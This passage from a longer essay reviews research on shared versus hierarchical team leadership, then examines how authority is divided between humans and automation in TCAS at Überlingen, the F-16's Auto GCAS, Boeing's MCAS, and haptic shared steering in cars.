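Some researchers measure shared leadership by asking members how far the team as a whole leads itself and averaging the answers. Others measure the density or centralization of the leadership network. D'Innocenzo and colleagues found that shared leadership was more strongly related to performance in the network studies. They also found a stronger relation in working organisations than in classrooms and laboratories. Student teams may not last long enough to benefit from shared leadership, but field studies also leave more room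 for other explanations, such as good organisations having both better teams and more relaxed managers.

The two meta-analyses have conflicting results on complex work. Wang and colleagues found that shared leadership was more strongly related to effectiveness when the work was more complex, while D'Innocenzo and colleagues found that it was more weakly related to performance when tasks were more complex. The difference may come partly from the outcomes they measured, since complex work could make shared leadership more satisfying without making it more productive. It may also come from which studies each group included or how it classified tasks. The evidence for the common advice to share leadership when work is complex is therefore mixed.

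Later studies have mostly examined why shared leadership is linked to better team performance. In *The shared leadership of teams*, another meta-analysis, Nicolaides and colleagues (2014) found that the team's confidence in itself explained part of the link. Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *How shared leadership affects team performance*, proposed that shared leadership works through trust and learning, and found support for this in a statistical model built on earlier studies. *A Meta Analysis of Horizontal Leadership and Knowledge Sharing* (2023) covered 23 studies and found that people share more knowledge where leadership is shared. All three explanations are plausible, but each rests largely on the same kind of evidence as the original link, which cannot show that sharing leadership caused the improvement.

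The same people often report on both leadership and results. This is a problem because members who enjoyed a project may remember everyone as having contributed and also rate the outcome generously, so their good mood alone can produce a correlation between shared leadership and performance. In 2007, Carson and colleagues criticized earlier studies for relying almost entirely on performance ratings from team members or managers outside the team. They asked the consulting teams' clients to rate performance instead, and still found that teams with more shared leadership did better.

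Some researchers still use the weaker method of surveying individuals. Bajcar, Babiak and colleagues (2026), in *Shared leadership and project success*, surveyed 320 team members in Poland and used their answers to model the path from shared leadership to project success. Individual engagement, team building and teamwork each explained part of the relation. Perceived fairness, perhaps the closest thing in the survey to legitimacy, was also tested but did not do so on its own. A survey of individuals can suggest what to test next, but it cannot separate what happened in a team from how one member felt about it.

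Even when performance is rated independently, success may lead teams to share leadership rather than result from it. In the trauma unit, seniors took back the lead when patients were in danger. If managers generally supervise failing teams more closely and leave successful ones alone, shared leadership would correlate with performance even if sharing did nothing for performance. To rule this out, researchers would need to randomly assign teams to different styles of leadership.

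The usual measures also do not record when each person led. Two members of a five-person team who lead jointly throughout a project can receive the same number of nominations as two who lead in turn, one during the design and the other during the launch, so the density of the network is the same. The meta-analyses therefore support having several leaders more directly than they support moving power between them as the task changes.

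Research on sport offers a rough comparison between these relations and the influence of leaders in general. *Do leaders actually influence sports performance* (Clare, Hardy and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 studies of 17,158 athletes and found a correlation of .21 between leadership and performance. The correlation was .34 for team captains, .18 for coaches and .15 for athletes who led informally. Captains are players with a recognised position, so this is some evidence that a colleague's influence counts for more when the team has formally acknowledged it. But the correlation for captains may also be higher because good teams find it easier to admire them.

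### The argument for a stable hierarchy

The main argument for hierarchy is that it saves people from having to settle who leads. Members know their roles and what to expect of one another, and one or two people with more influence than the rest can guide the discussion, allocate resources and reach a decision quickly. If the lead moves with the task, the team has to decide again who leads each time the task changes. Three specialists may each sincerely believe that the task calls for their own expertise, and their argument delays the work itself, such as setting the price of a kettle.

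Edwin Locke, a psychologist known for his work on goal-setting, defended top-down leadership in a 2007 exchange with Craig Pearce and Jay Conger in *The Leadership Quarterly*. He argued that some decisions belong to the person at the head of an organisation. Helen Timperley, who studied schools, warned in 2005 that spreading leadership among more people could mean a "greater distribution of incompetence".

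Supporters of shared leadership now accept much of Locke's position. In *Shared Leadership 2.0*, Wassenaar, Pearce and Lorinkova (2025) write that most human endeavours need both leadership from the top and shared leadership. They describe shared leadership as moving influence to the person whose knowledge and skills suit the task. In 2003, Pearce and Conger had already treated leadership from the top as part of the process of sharing. The remaining disagreement is therefore mostly about which decisions the person at the top should keep, which is harder to test than whether to have a hierarchy at all.

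Wassenaar and colleagues also claim that shared leadership predicts results better than vertical leadership does. Pearce has a stake in the idea, having written the first major empirical article on it with Henry Sims. That article took six years to reach print, after several leading journals rejected it because their editors did not think shared leadership was leadership. Even if the claim is true, sharing leadership may not be what helps, because teams that share it may do better for the reasons already given.

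A different objection to hierarchy is that it makes people compete. Members at the top may keep resources for themselves, and those at the bottom may keep quiet because they expect to be ignored. Hays and colleagues thought that hierarchy could either cause competition or help coordination, depending on how unequal the members' status was. Status depends on others' continual judgements, so people can hope to gain more of it and may compete for it. If a team already competes for status, giving some members much more power should make people hide what they know. When members respect one another about equally, differences in power might help them coordinate.

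A survey of working teams and an experiment with undergraduates tested this theory. In both, concentrating power in a few members led to more knowledge hiding and worse performance in teams where status was very unequal. Where status was more equal, concentrated power made no difference in the working teams but improved performance in the experiment. Only the experiment therefore supports the part of the theory that favours hierarchy.

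A third study by Hays and colleagues bears more directly on teams in which power moves. In teams with very unequal status, the harm was greater when the powerful members were not the most respected ones. A change of task can suddenly create this mismatch, for instance if the pricing comes to depend on a junior analyst nobody has paid much attention to. Hays and colleagues did not study such shifts, but their results suggest that these are the ones team members would be most likely to resent. A team that wants the analyst to lead the pricing would do well to show that it respects her before the pricing begins.

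Research by Ajay Mehra and colleagues (2006) suggests that confusion is a real danger but can be avoided. They found no overall advantage for teams with several leaders over teams centred on one. However, teams whose several leaders recognised one another as leaders performed better than both single-leader teams and teams whose several leaders lacked this mutual recognition. The pilots' spoken exchange secures the same kind of agreement, though a project team has more time to reach it and usually has no set phrase for doing so.

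Hierarchy also has the advantage of showing whom to hold responsible, which Wassenaar and colleagues agree is useful. In a company, that person is likely to be the project manager, even if the marketing specialist led the pricing. Under the consistency rule, the manager had enough authority to be held responsible if she was allowed to overrule him, but she may have lacked the ability, since the team followed him because he understood the market better.

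Follett thought each person should take responsibility according to their function in the whole. On that view, the marketing specialist would answer for the price. But if the kettle failed because the engineer resented the specialist's lead and kept quiet about the cost of the heating element, both would be partly at fault, and perhaps the manager too, for not noticing.

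## Aircraft collision avoidance: warning the pilot or taking the controls

Pilots about to hit another aircraft or the ground have a few seconds to act, and may not have noticed the danger. Engineers have built some systems that warn the pilot and others that take the controls. Airliners carry a system that warns crews about other aircraft, while some American fighters carry one that automatically pulls them away from the ground. The Boeing 737 MAX had software that could push its nose down without any action by the pilot.

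### Two commands at Überlingen

Airliners use the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS (called ACAS in international rules). It works independently of air traffic controllers, exchanging radio signals with nearby aircraft and recalculating every second the time until their closest approach. At cruising height, a voice says "traffic, traffic" about 48 seconds before that point. If the aircraft are still on course to pass too close with 35 seconds left, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, a spoken and displayed instruction to climb or descend. The computers on the two aircraft coordinate, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". TCAS does not move the controls. Its designers assumed that pilots would start the manoeuvre within five seconds.

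On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 freighter were converging near Überlingen, in southern Germany, at about 36,000 feet. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, reconstructs what happened from the flight recorders, the radio traffic and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer.

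The Tupolev's crew had been discussing the other aircraft for more than a minute and a half when "traffic, traffic" sounded. Seven seconds later, the controller told them to descend quickly because of crossing traffic. The instructor in command told the pilot flying to descend, and he pushed the nose down just as TCAS called out "climb, climb". A co-pilot sitting behind them, with no duties on this flight, pointed out that the system was calling for a climb. "He is guiding us down", the instructor answered, meaning the controller. The controller had heard no reply, so he repeated his instruction, and the crew kept descending.

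The freighter's crew heard "descend, descend" just as the Tupolev's crew heard "climb, climb". The freighter's captain obeyed, and 12 seconds later he was descending at the required rate. His crew reported the manoeuvre by radio 23 seconds after the advisory, but the controller had moved to another screen to deal with a third aircraft, whose crew was calling at the same time, and he did not hear the report. Thirteen seconds after the report, the two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

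Either command alone would probably have been enough. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, although late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened. It also assumed that the Tupolev's crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. The controller could not know about the advisories, because TCAS had no link to the ground and his radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds. TCAS had no information about his instruction either. It could reverse an advisory if a crew went the wrong way, but only after one aircraft was more than 100 feet past the other in height, and these two were descending at almost the same height. Engineers later changed the software to detect two aircraft climbing or descending together.

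### Rules that did not rank the commands

Neither crew had a clear international rule for choosing between the two commands. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel, described TCAS as an aid in its procedures for pilots and preserved the captain's "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict. Its procedures for controllers barred them from redirecting an aircraft once the pilot had reported following an advisory. That rule did not apply because the controller gave his instruction before any such report reached him.

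Clearer wording existed in less prominent places. A technical annex warned pilots against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to an advisory, though few pilots were likely to look for operating instructions there. ICAO (2002) reminded its member states that training guidance from 1997 had already covered the conflict and advised pilots to follow the advisory. The BFU agreed that this guidance was much clearer but found that it partly contradicted the main rules.

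Expert readers could therefore reach the opposite conclusion. A commentary in FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, argued that ICAO's rules gave precedence to the controller, and that TCAS was for regions without air traffic control or for failures such as the loss of radio contact.

The Tupolev's manual contained the same contradiction. One passage described TCAS as an additional instrument and correctly following the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision. Another prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS advisory. The manual gave the ground-proximity warning priority if it sounded together with TCAS, but did not rank TCAS against a controller in the same way.

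The freighter's crew had more consistent instructions. Their manuals allowed them to disregard an advisory in narrow circumstances, such as when they had clearly identified the other aircraft and saw no need to change course, but warned them against doing the opposite of what it advised. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, concludes that both crews followed their own procedures and that the difference between those procedures led to the accident. This is slightly oversimplified, because the Tupolev's crew could not have obeyed the controller without breaking their own procedures' ban on opposing an advisory.

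Training might have helped them choose. The Tupolev's pilots had studied TCAS in a classroom and aboard a parked aircraft, but had not practised with it in a simulator. According to the airline, they had never received an advisory in flight. They had perhaps ten seconds to decide, and the organisations responsible for their training had left the question open for years.

The same conflict had nearly caused a collision over Japan in January 2001. According to FlightGlobal, the pilot of a Boeing 747 ignored an advisory to climb because he was already descending on a controller's instruction. A DC-10 crew followed the matching advisory to descend. The pilots could see each other and manoeuvred violently to avoid colliding, passing about 10 metres apart. Japan published its investigation on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision.

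### Why the advisory now comes first

ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) reports that the organisation responded in August 2002 by urging member states to make sure that pilots followed advisories and did not manoeuvre against them, even if a controller's instruction conflicted. In 2003, ICAO strengthened the procedures for pilots and required airlines to include policies and training on TCAS in their operations manuals. Under current guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, crews must follow an advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must notify the controller immediately.

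The BFU argued for ranking the machine above a controller who can see all the traffic because an advisory appears only after the ordinary methods of keeping aircraft apart, including the controller, have failed. There is then no time to consult anyone, and the crew "has no better basis for a decision". The machine also coordinates the two aircraft. A pilot who ignores an advisory and flies level loses half of the available separation, and a pilot who goes the other way may move towards an aircraft that is manoeuvring to avoid his.

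An advisory takes priority only briefly. Once a crew leaves its assigned height to follow one, the controller stops being responsible for keeping the affected aircraft apart. He becomes responsible again when the crew reports that it is back on its assigned course, or returning to it, and he acknowledges the report. This return of responsibility is confirmed much as two pilots confirm an exchange of the controls, but the crew does not wait for the controller's agreement before following an advisory, since waiting would defeat the purpose. At Überlingen, the controller still believed he was in charge of both aircraft's heights when one crew had already begun to follow TCAS. The BFU wanted equipment that would send advisories to controllers automatically, so they would not depend on a busy pilot's radio call.

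### Who answered for the collision

By law, the German investigators could not assign blame. They named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the advisory. They also named underlying causes, including the inconsistent rules and the way Zurich staffed its night shift. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that the freighter's pilots were the only people not criticized.

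The controller was alone because his colleague had gone to rest, an unofficial practice that managers had tolerated for years. He was working at two screens with different scales. Maintenance on the radar system had disabled a visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision, and nobody had made sure he knew. His main telephone line was also out of service. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own equipment and tried eleven times to call him.

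The BFU concluded that the controller could not perform all these tasks safely. The consistency rule applies to the people who arranged his shift as much as to him. The company had made him responsible for all the traffic while taking away several of the things that enabled him to handle it.

The courts looked mainly at the organisation. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four employees of Skyguide, the company that ran air traffic control in Zurich, of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. In a separate case, a German court ruled in 2006 that Germany was liable because it had never validly handed over control of that airspace to Skyguide. Germany appealed, and the case was settled. In 2004, before either ruling, a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed the controller at his home.

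### When a warning is not enough

The pilots at Überlingen were awake and had time to act on the right command, but fighter pilots are sometimes unconscious and have too little time to act. Hard turns can drain the blood from a pilot's brain, and a disoriented pilot may not know which way is up. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), an article from the Air Force Research Laboratory, reports that crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of deaths among F-16 pilots.

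The Air Force tried warnings first. Amy Burns, who managed the laboratory's programme, told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had received six different warning systems without any change in the accident rate per flight hour. A warning could not save a pilot who was unconscious or otherwise unable to recover the aircraft. The systems also tended to sound too early, and annoyed pilots ignored them or switched them off. The flat accident rate does not prove that the warnings saved no one, since other risks may have grown over the same years, but it was good reason to doubt that another warning system would help much.

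The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on F-16s in September 2014, takes the controls instead. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, the computer uses satellite and inertial navigation to find the aircraft's position on the map and builds a profile of the highest points ahead. It also keeps calculating the path the aircraft would follow if it began to pull up. When this path is about to touch the profile, Auto GCAS rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, which makes everything on board feel five times as heavy as normal. It then releases the controls.

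Previous systems relied on height. Auto GCAS relies on time, because a height that is safe in a shallow dive may be far too low in a steep, fast one. (The F-22, a newer fighter, uses the same automatic recovery but triggers it at a preset altitude, which is simpler and cruder.)

Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a rescue during a training flight. A student pulling more than 8 g passed out, and his F-16 fell from an altitude of over three miles to under 4,400 feet in seconds. His instructor could do nothing but repeat "Two recover" over the radio. With less than four seconds left before impact, the jet rolled upright, climbed and levelled off. The instructor learned only from the cockpit recording that the software had flown the recovery.

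### Four seconds from the ground

A simplified example suggests why a person may fail when given only as much time as a machine needs. Suppose an F-16 is flying at 250 metres per second, nearly 500 knots, in a 30-degree dive with its wings tilted. It is losing 125 metres of height per second, so at 500 metres up it is four seconds from the ground.

At 5 g, about 1 g is needed to counter gravity, which leaves roughly 4 g, or 39 metres per second squared, to bend the flight path upwards. The path is then an arc with this radius:

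250² ÷ 39 ≈ 1,600 metres

Levelling off from a 30-degree dive along that arc uses up this much height:

1,600 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 210 metres

That leaves about 290 metres to spare, which the aircraft will lose in 2.3 seconds, so the pull-up has to begin before then. Assume that rolling the wings level before the pull-up takes one second, and that a surprised pilot needs one second to notice a warning, another to decide what to do, and half a second to start moving the stick.

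| Step | Pilot after a warning | Auto GCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the danger | 1.0 s | already monitoring |
| Decide and start to act | 1.5 s | 0.1 s |
| Roll the wings level | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Pull-up begins after | 3.5 s | 1.1 s |
| Latest moment for the pull-up | 2.3 s | 2.3 s |

The pilot is 1.2 seconds too late, while the machine has 1.2 seconds to spare. The reaction times are round numbers, and different ones would change these margins. If the pilot needed the five seconds that TCAS allows, the aircraft would hit the ground before he moved the stick. A pilot diving at a target on purpose already knows he must pull up and might do so in time, but an unconscious pilot would not pull up at all.

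### Why not interfering ranked above saving the aircraft

Auto GCAS would still do nothing with 1.2 seconds to spare. Its designers wanted it to wait until a competent pilot would certainly have acted, and they looked for that point by asking pilots to fly at the ground at many different angles. Burns told Air Force Magazine that pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds, so the team set the system to act when between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds remained. The magazine describes the 1.5 seconds as time before impact, but a pull-up begun that late would fail in the example above, so the figures make more sense as the time left before a recovery would come too late.

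Shapiro's requirements for the system are, in order of priority, to do no harm, to avoid interfering with the pilot's work, and to prevent collisions. In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (2011), Whitcomb and colleagues, the system's developers, also rank avoiding nuisance activations above recovering the aircraft.

This order is surprising in a system that exists to prevent crashes. One reason for it is that fighter pilots have to fly low, dive at targets and stay close to other aircraft, so an unexpected 5 g climb would spoil an attack and could cause a collision with a neighbour. The other reason, which comes from the history of the warnings, is that a pilot who finds the system a nuisance can switch it off. If a cautious version could prevent 98 per cent of crashes but annoyed pilots so much that they turned it off on half their flights,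 it would prevent only about 49 per cent. A version that intervened later and prevented 90 per cent would save far more people if pilots left it on.

These percentages are only illustrative, but the ranking does have a drawback, because waiting until the last moment leaves less margin for errors in the map, the navigation or the estimate of how quickly the aircraft will respond. To address this, the developers tested the recovery thoroughly. Shapiro reports 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure by the autumn of 2010.

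The pilot keeps some authority throughout. A display of converging arrows and a sound precede the takeover, and the pilot can override or disable the system. He can also pull harder than 5 g, as the first pilot it saved did. He pulled 7 g and recovered higher than he would have with the automatic manoeuvre alone. If he does nothing, the machine returns the controls when the aircraft is on a safe path. A pilot who has just woken up is in a poor state to take them, but he is at least moving away from the ground. (Cars that return control to inattentive drivers in traffic have a harder problem.)

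### Counting the aircraft saved

*Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Neither organisation dates its total. The lower count seems to be in the later text, because the laboratory describes the system's 2019 introduction on the F-35 fighter as past, while Lockheed Martin describes it as planned for June 2019. However, the manufacturer may have updated its number without rewriting the rest. The most recent total is around a dozen aircraft.

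Both organisations helped to develop the system, and counting some incidents as saves requires a judgement about what the pilot would have done without it. The first pilot, for example, was conscious and pulled on the stick himself. Still, the figure is impressive compared with the Air Force's forecast, which Shapiro reported in about 2016, that the system would save 10 lives and upwards of 14 aircraft over the F-16's entire remaining service.

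The system already worked in the early 1990s, according to Shapiro, but the Air Force halted the programme because of accident data that later proved unusable. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, noticed that the data contained no flying hours, so nobody could calculate a rate. When he added the hours, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too late or became incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure. Two more F-16 pilots died in the last two months of 2014, while the Air Force was still installing the software.

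The laboratory then worked on a system to prevent collisions between fighters in training. The aircraft continuously exchange data and agree on a pair of escape manoeuvres, as TCAS computers do, but the computers also fly them, so a pilot cannot climb when he should descend. However, the best way to avoid another aircraft may lead into the ground, and pulling up from the ground may lead into another aircraft. Before combining the ground and aircraft avoidance systems, Burns's team had to make each take account of the other's danger. The engineers could decide in advance, in software, which danger took priority, whereas nobody had managed to settle priorities in advance for the Tupolev's crew.

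### MCAS: too much authority for one sensor

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, also acted without the pilot, though it was meant to improve the 737 MAX's handling, not to avoid collisions. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. When its nose was high relative to the oncoming air, the engines tended to push it up further, and the control column became too light in the pilot's hands. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down.

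The original version of MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air, although the aircraft had two. If this sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down in level flight. Pilots could counter it with switches on the control wheel, but it could act again five seconds after they released the switches, with no limit on how many times. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

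In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia triggered MCAS more than 20 times. The captain repeatedly brought the nose back up, then handed the controls to the first officer, who corrected it less. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, but that crew cut the power to the stabiliser's motor and landed safely. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew also cut the power, but could not turn the stabiliser by hand at high speed. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

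By the standard of the consistency rule, Boeing gave MCAS more authority than ability. MCAS could repeatedly move one of the most powerful control surfaces on the aircraft, but it relied on a single sensor for evidence of danger and could not detect when that sensor was wrong. Auto GCAS also has great authority, but its designers limited when it could act and made doing no harm their first priority.

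Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement and counter it within about four seconds. In both accidents, though, the false reading also set off other alarms. The Lion Air crew also did not know that MCAS existed, whereas an attending surgeon who covers for a resident's inexperience knows that the resident is operating.

The American regulator allowed the aircraft to return to service in November 2020 after Boeing redesigned the software. MCAS is now more capable, because it compares both sensors and stays inactive if they disagree. It also has less authority, because it acts only once each time the nose rises too high and the pilots can always overcome it with the control column.

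Indonesian investigators attributed the Lion Air crash to a combination of design, maintenance and the crew's handling. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve an American criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the regulator over MCAS. Prosecutors charged one person, a former chief technical pilot, with misleading the regulator about the software, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

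## Steering shared between driver and car

In haptic (touch-based) shared control, a driver can overrule a car's automation by pushing harder on the steering wheel, much as pilots can now overcome MCAS with the control column. A motor and the driver's hands each apply a turning force, or torque, to the wheel, and the wheel's resulting angle steers the car as usual. The driver can feel where the automation is steering, and sensors can measure how hard the driver resists. Car makers already sell a basic version, called lane-keeping assistance.

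Control shifts gradually between the driver and the car whenever the driver or the motor pushes harder or eases off, without anyone having to press a button or say a phrase.

### From the reins to the steering wheel

The idea owes much to horse riding. *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (Flemisch, Adams and colleagues, 2003) asks readers to imagine cycling through a crowded park. The cyclist has to keep stopping because he can't read his map and steer at the same time. A mounted policeman rides easily through the same crowd while attending to the people around him. His horse avoids trees and people by instinct, and he feels what it is doing through the reins and saddle.

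The comparison was a response to automation in airliners. On some aircraft, pilots had spring-loaded controls that did not let them feel what the computers or the other pilot were doing, and for much of the flight they only set targets for an autopilot. Researchers often quoted pilots as asking, "What is it doing now?" Flemisch and his co-authors, most of whom worked at NASA, imagined a vehicle that would avoid obstacles and let its operator feel, perhaps through a joystick, where it was heading. Operators could take more direct command by tightening their grip.

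The researchers who proposed the horse metaphor warned that riding takes training and vigilance, and that engineers were not about to build anything as intelligent as a horse. In a debate published with colleagues, de Winter adds that riding is also dangerous. He also objects that the metaphor is no guide to building such a vehicle, which is the more serious problem. *The H-Metaphor as an Example for Cooperative Vehicle Driving* (2011) describes one attempt, the H-Mode project, in which the automation could drive almost alone but the driver stayed active by cooperating with it.

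*Haptic shared control* (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011) gives a definition that engineers can apply more directly, in which the person and the automation both exert forces on a control whose position remains the direct input to the vehicle. If the steering wheel is at 15 degrees, the car steers the same way whether the driver or the automation turned it. Software that blends two commands, as in some assistive robot arms, breaks this link. An experimental aircraft stick also broke it. The stick sent the computer's commands to the aircraft while it was centred, and the pilot felt those commands only as disturbances to resist. Abbink and colleagues expected pilots to find it hard to know when and how to disagree with such a system.

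### Two springs on one wheel

In 2005, Griffiths and Gillespie described the automation as a virtual spring that attaches the steering wheel to a moving "home" angle. The driver's arms behave roughly like a second spring, which the driver can stiffen by tensing their muscles.

Suppose the driver pulls towards angle A and the automation towards angle B. Stiffness is the torque that each applies for every degree between the wheel and its target. If the driver's stiffness is h, the automation's is c, and the wheel is at angle x, the driver's torque is h(A − x) and the automation's is c(B − x). The wheel settles where the two cancel out:

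h(A − x) + c(B − x) = 0

x = (hA + cB) / (h + c)

The wheel settles at an average of the driver's and the automation's target angles, weighted by stiffness. For example, suppose a driver aims for 20 degrees to steer around a motorcyclist, but the automation has not detected the motorcyclist and pulls towards 0. If the driver's stiffness h is 3 and the automation's stiffness c is 1, the wheel settles at 60 ÷ 4 = 15 degrees. If the driver stiffens to h = 9, it settles at 180 ÷ 10 = 18 degrees.

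The driver has to apply more torque to get closer to the angle she wants. If one unit of stiffness is 0.1 newton metres per degree, she holds a steady 1.5 newton metres at 15 degrees and 1.8 at 18. (One newton metre is roughly the turning effect of a 100-gram weight at the end of a metre-long stick.) If the automation were much stiffer, with c = 9, a driver with h = 3 would reach only 5 degrees and have to apply 4.5 newton metres. If the driver lets go, the wheel settles at the automation's angle, 0 degrees.

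Designers can protect the driver's authority by limiting the motor's torque. *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020) used a simulator whose motor could produce 70 newton metres, but limited the guidance to 5 newton metres so that drivers could overrule it at any time. Suppose the driver steers toward 20 degrees and the automation toward 0, with equal stiffness. Without the limit, the wheel would settle at 10 degrees, with each pulling at 9 newton metres. With the limit, it would settle at about 14 degrees, closer to the driver's angle.

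The driver can also compensate by aiming beyond the angle she wants. With the original stiffnesses of 3 and 1, aiming for about 27 degrees brings the wheel to 20. But if the automation then fails and stops applying torque, her arms will turn the wheel on towards 27 until she corrects it. This is one way getting used to guidance could cause trouble when it stops.

The model shows only where the wheel comes to rest, leaving out the wheel's inertia and the driver's reaction time. It also omits a third torque, from the tyres, which tends to pull the wheel back towards the centre, so the real angles in this example would be smaller. The model treats the driver's target as fixed, but a driver who feels an unexpected pull might look again, notice a car in the next lane and change her mind. Abbink and colleagues describe drivers who ignore the force by staying relaxed, resist it by tensing, or amplify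 it by actively giving way.

### Choosing and varying the car's stiffness

Designers have to choose how stiff to make the car's steering guidance without knowing whether the driver or the automation will be right. Stiffer guidance improves steering more when the automation is correct, but makes the automation's errors harder to overpower. Abbink and colleagues call this stiffness the level of haptic authority. They found that none of the researchers who had tested fixed levels on drivers explained how they had chosen the forces, and that trial and error seemed to be the usual method.

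The stiffness can vary with the car's position in the lane, for instance, so that the motor applies no torque until the car drifts beyond set limits. This bandwidth guidance leaves the driver to steer alone near the middle of the lane. The stiffness can also vary with speed, so that the torque fades as the car goes faster.

Some designers adjust the guidance to the driver's state. *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (2021) reports an experiment in which 18 people made double lane changes in a simulator, both attentively and while distracted. They drove without guidance, with guidance of fixed authority, and with guidance whose authority varied with the electrical activity of their forearm muscles. Adaptive guidance lowered drivers' workload and their risk of leaving the lane compared with either alternative, whether or not they were distracted.

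With fixed guidance, distracted drivers tended to loosen their grip and follow the wheel. In the spring model, this lowers h and the wheel moves towards the automation's angle. That helps if the automation is right, but it also means that the drivers least likely to notice an error resist it the least.

*Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms* (2020) proposes a controller that yields when the driver's arms are stiff enough to steer well, and can take more authority when they are not. Tensing the arms therefore both turns the wheel and reduces the car's share of control. The evidence comes from computer simulations of obstacle avoidance. Real drivers may grip the wheel hard because they are frightened, so stiffness is an imperfect sign that they know what to do.

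Lane changes are harder to share than lane keeping because the driver and the automation may be steering for different lanes. Wu, Zhao and Yu (2025), in *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors*, review several recent solutions. One treats the manoeuvre as a game in which the driver moves first and the automation follows the driver's intended path. Others divide authority according to estimated risk, for instance by calculating from recorded driving how small a gap is acceptable. Another intervenes only when the car is about to violate a safety constraint on the lane change.

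Wu and colleagues argue that these controllers mostly neglect speed, which determines whether the car fits into the gap. Their own controller adds acceleration or braking to the driver's. It models the driver as switching unpredictably between finding the task easy and finding it difficult, and must estimate which is the case. In simulations based on recorded traffic, the main version shortened lane changes and reduced disturbances to the speed of the car behind. A second version, which limits how much the automation does, was more comfortable but somewhat less stable and efficient. No one drove with either version, so the simulations don't show how people would react when the car adds acceleration.

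### Better lane keeping, and faster driving

In ordinary driving, haptic guidance usually helps people keep to their lane. Griffiths and Gillespie found that a light virtual spring improved path following by at least 30 per cent and reduced the need to watch the road by about 29 per cent, though they tested only 11 people. Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter (2015), in *Should Drivers Be Operating Within an Automation-Free Bandwidth?*, compared continuous with bandwidth guidance in a simulator with 32 participants. According to de Winter and colleagues, these drivers were on average 23 centimetres from the lane centre when steering manually, and 14 or 16 centimetres with guidance, depending on the type.

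The gain was smaller on a narrow road. In *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, Melman, de Winter and Abbink (2017) measured an average distance from the centre of 8.7 centimetres without guidance and 7.4 with it. Drivers also went faster with guidance, at 113.3 kilometres per hour instead of 105.7. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so they would have needed about 15 per cent more road to stop, and a gain of 1.3 centimetres seems too small to justify that. The researchers prevented the speeding by gradually reducing the torque above a set speed.

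Abbink's better evidence for sharing control, as opposed to guidance in general, is a 2012 experiment by Mulder and others. Drivers with haptic guidance kept to their lane more closely than either manual drivers or the same guidance with nobody holding the wheel. But the guidance torques were small and steered poorly by themselves, so the guidance alone was easy to outperform. De Winter points out that automation built to steer alone can already keep a car closer to the lane centre than human drivers do.

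### When the automation fails silently

Abbink bases his case for shared steering mainly on what happens when the automation fails. In a 2008 simulator experiment by Flemisch and others, a sensor failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers who were sharing the steering stayed in their lane, while all those who had left the steering to the automation drove off the road. De Winter replies that a complete failure at the worst possible moment, with a driver who does not know the system's limits, is rare.

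George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, had 24 people overtake slower traffic on a two-way rural road in a virtual-reality simulator. The car's speed was fixed at 50 kilometres per hour, and participants controlled only the steering. Each drove once manually, four times with shared control and four times with traded control. In traded control, the automation gave up the steering when the driver's torque exceeded 0.2 newton metres and gradually took it back after the driver had eased off for more than a second. On every automated drive, the automation failed at some point by following a path into a motorcyclist, with no alarm.

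Drivers reacted faster under shared control than under traded control, by 1.33 standard deviations, a large difference. They also used lower peak torque and had a longer time to collision. But the researchers detected a reaction from the first conflict between the driver's and the automation's torques under shared control, and from the transfer of authority under traded control, so part of the difference in reaction time may come from the measurement. The researchers had also told participants that the automation might cause collisions, so the participants were probably more alert than drivers who had used a reliable system for months.

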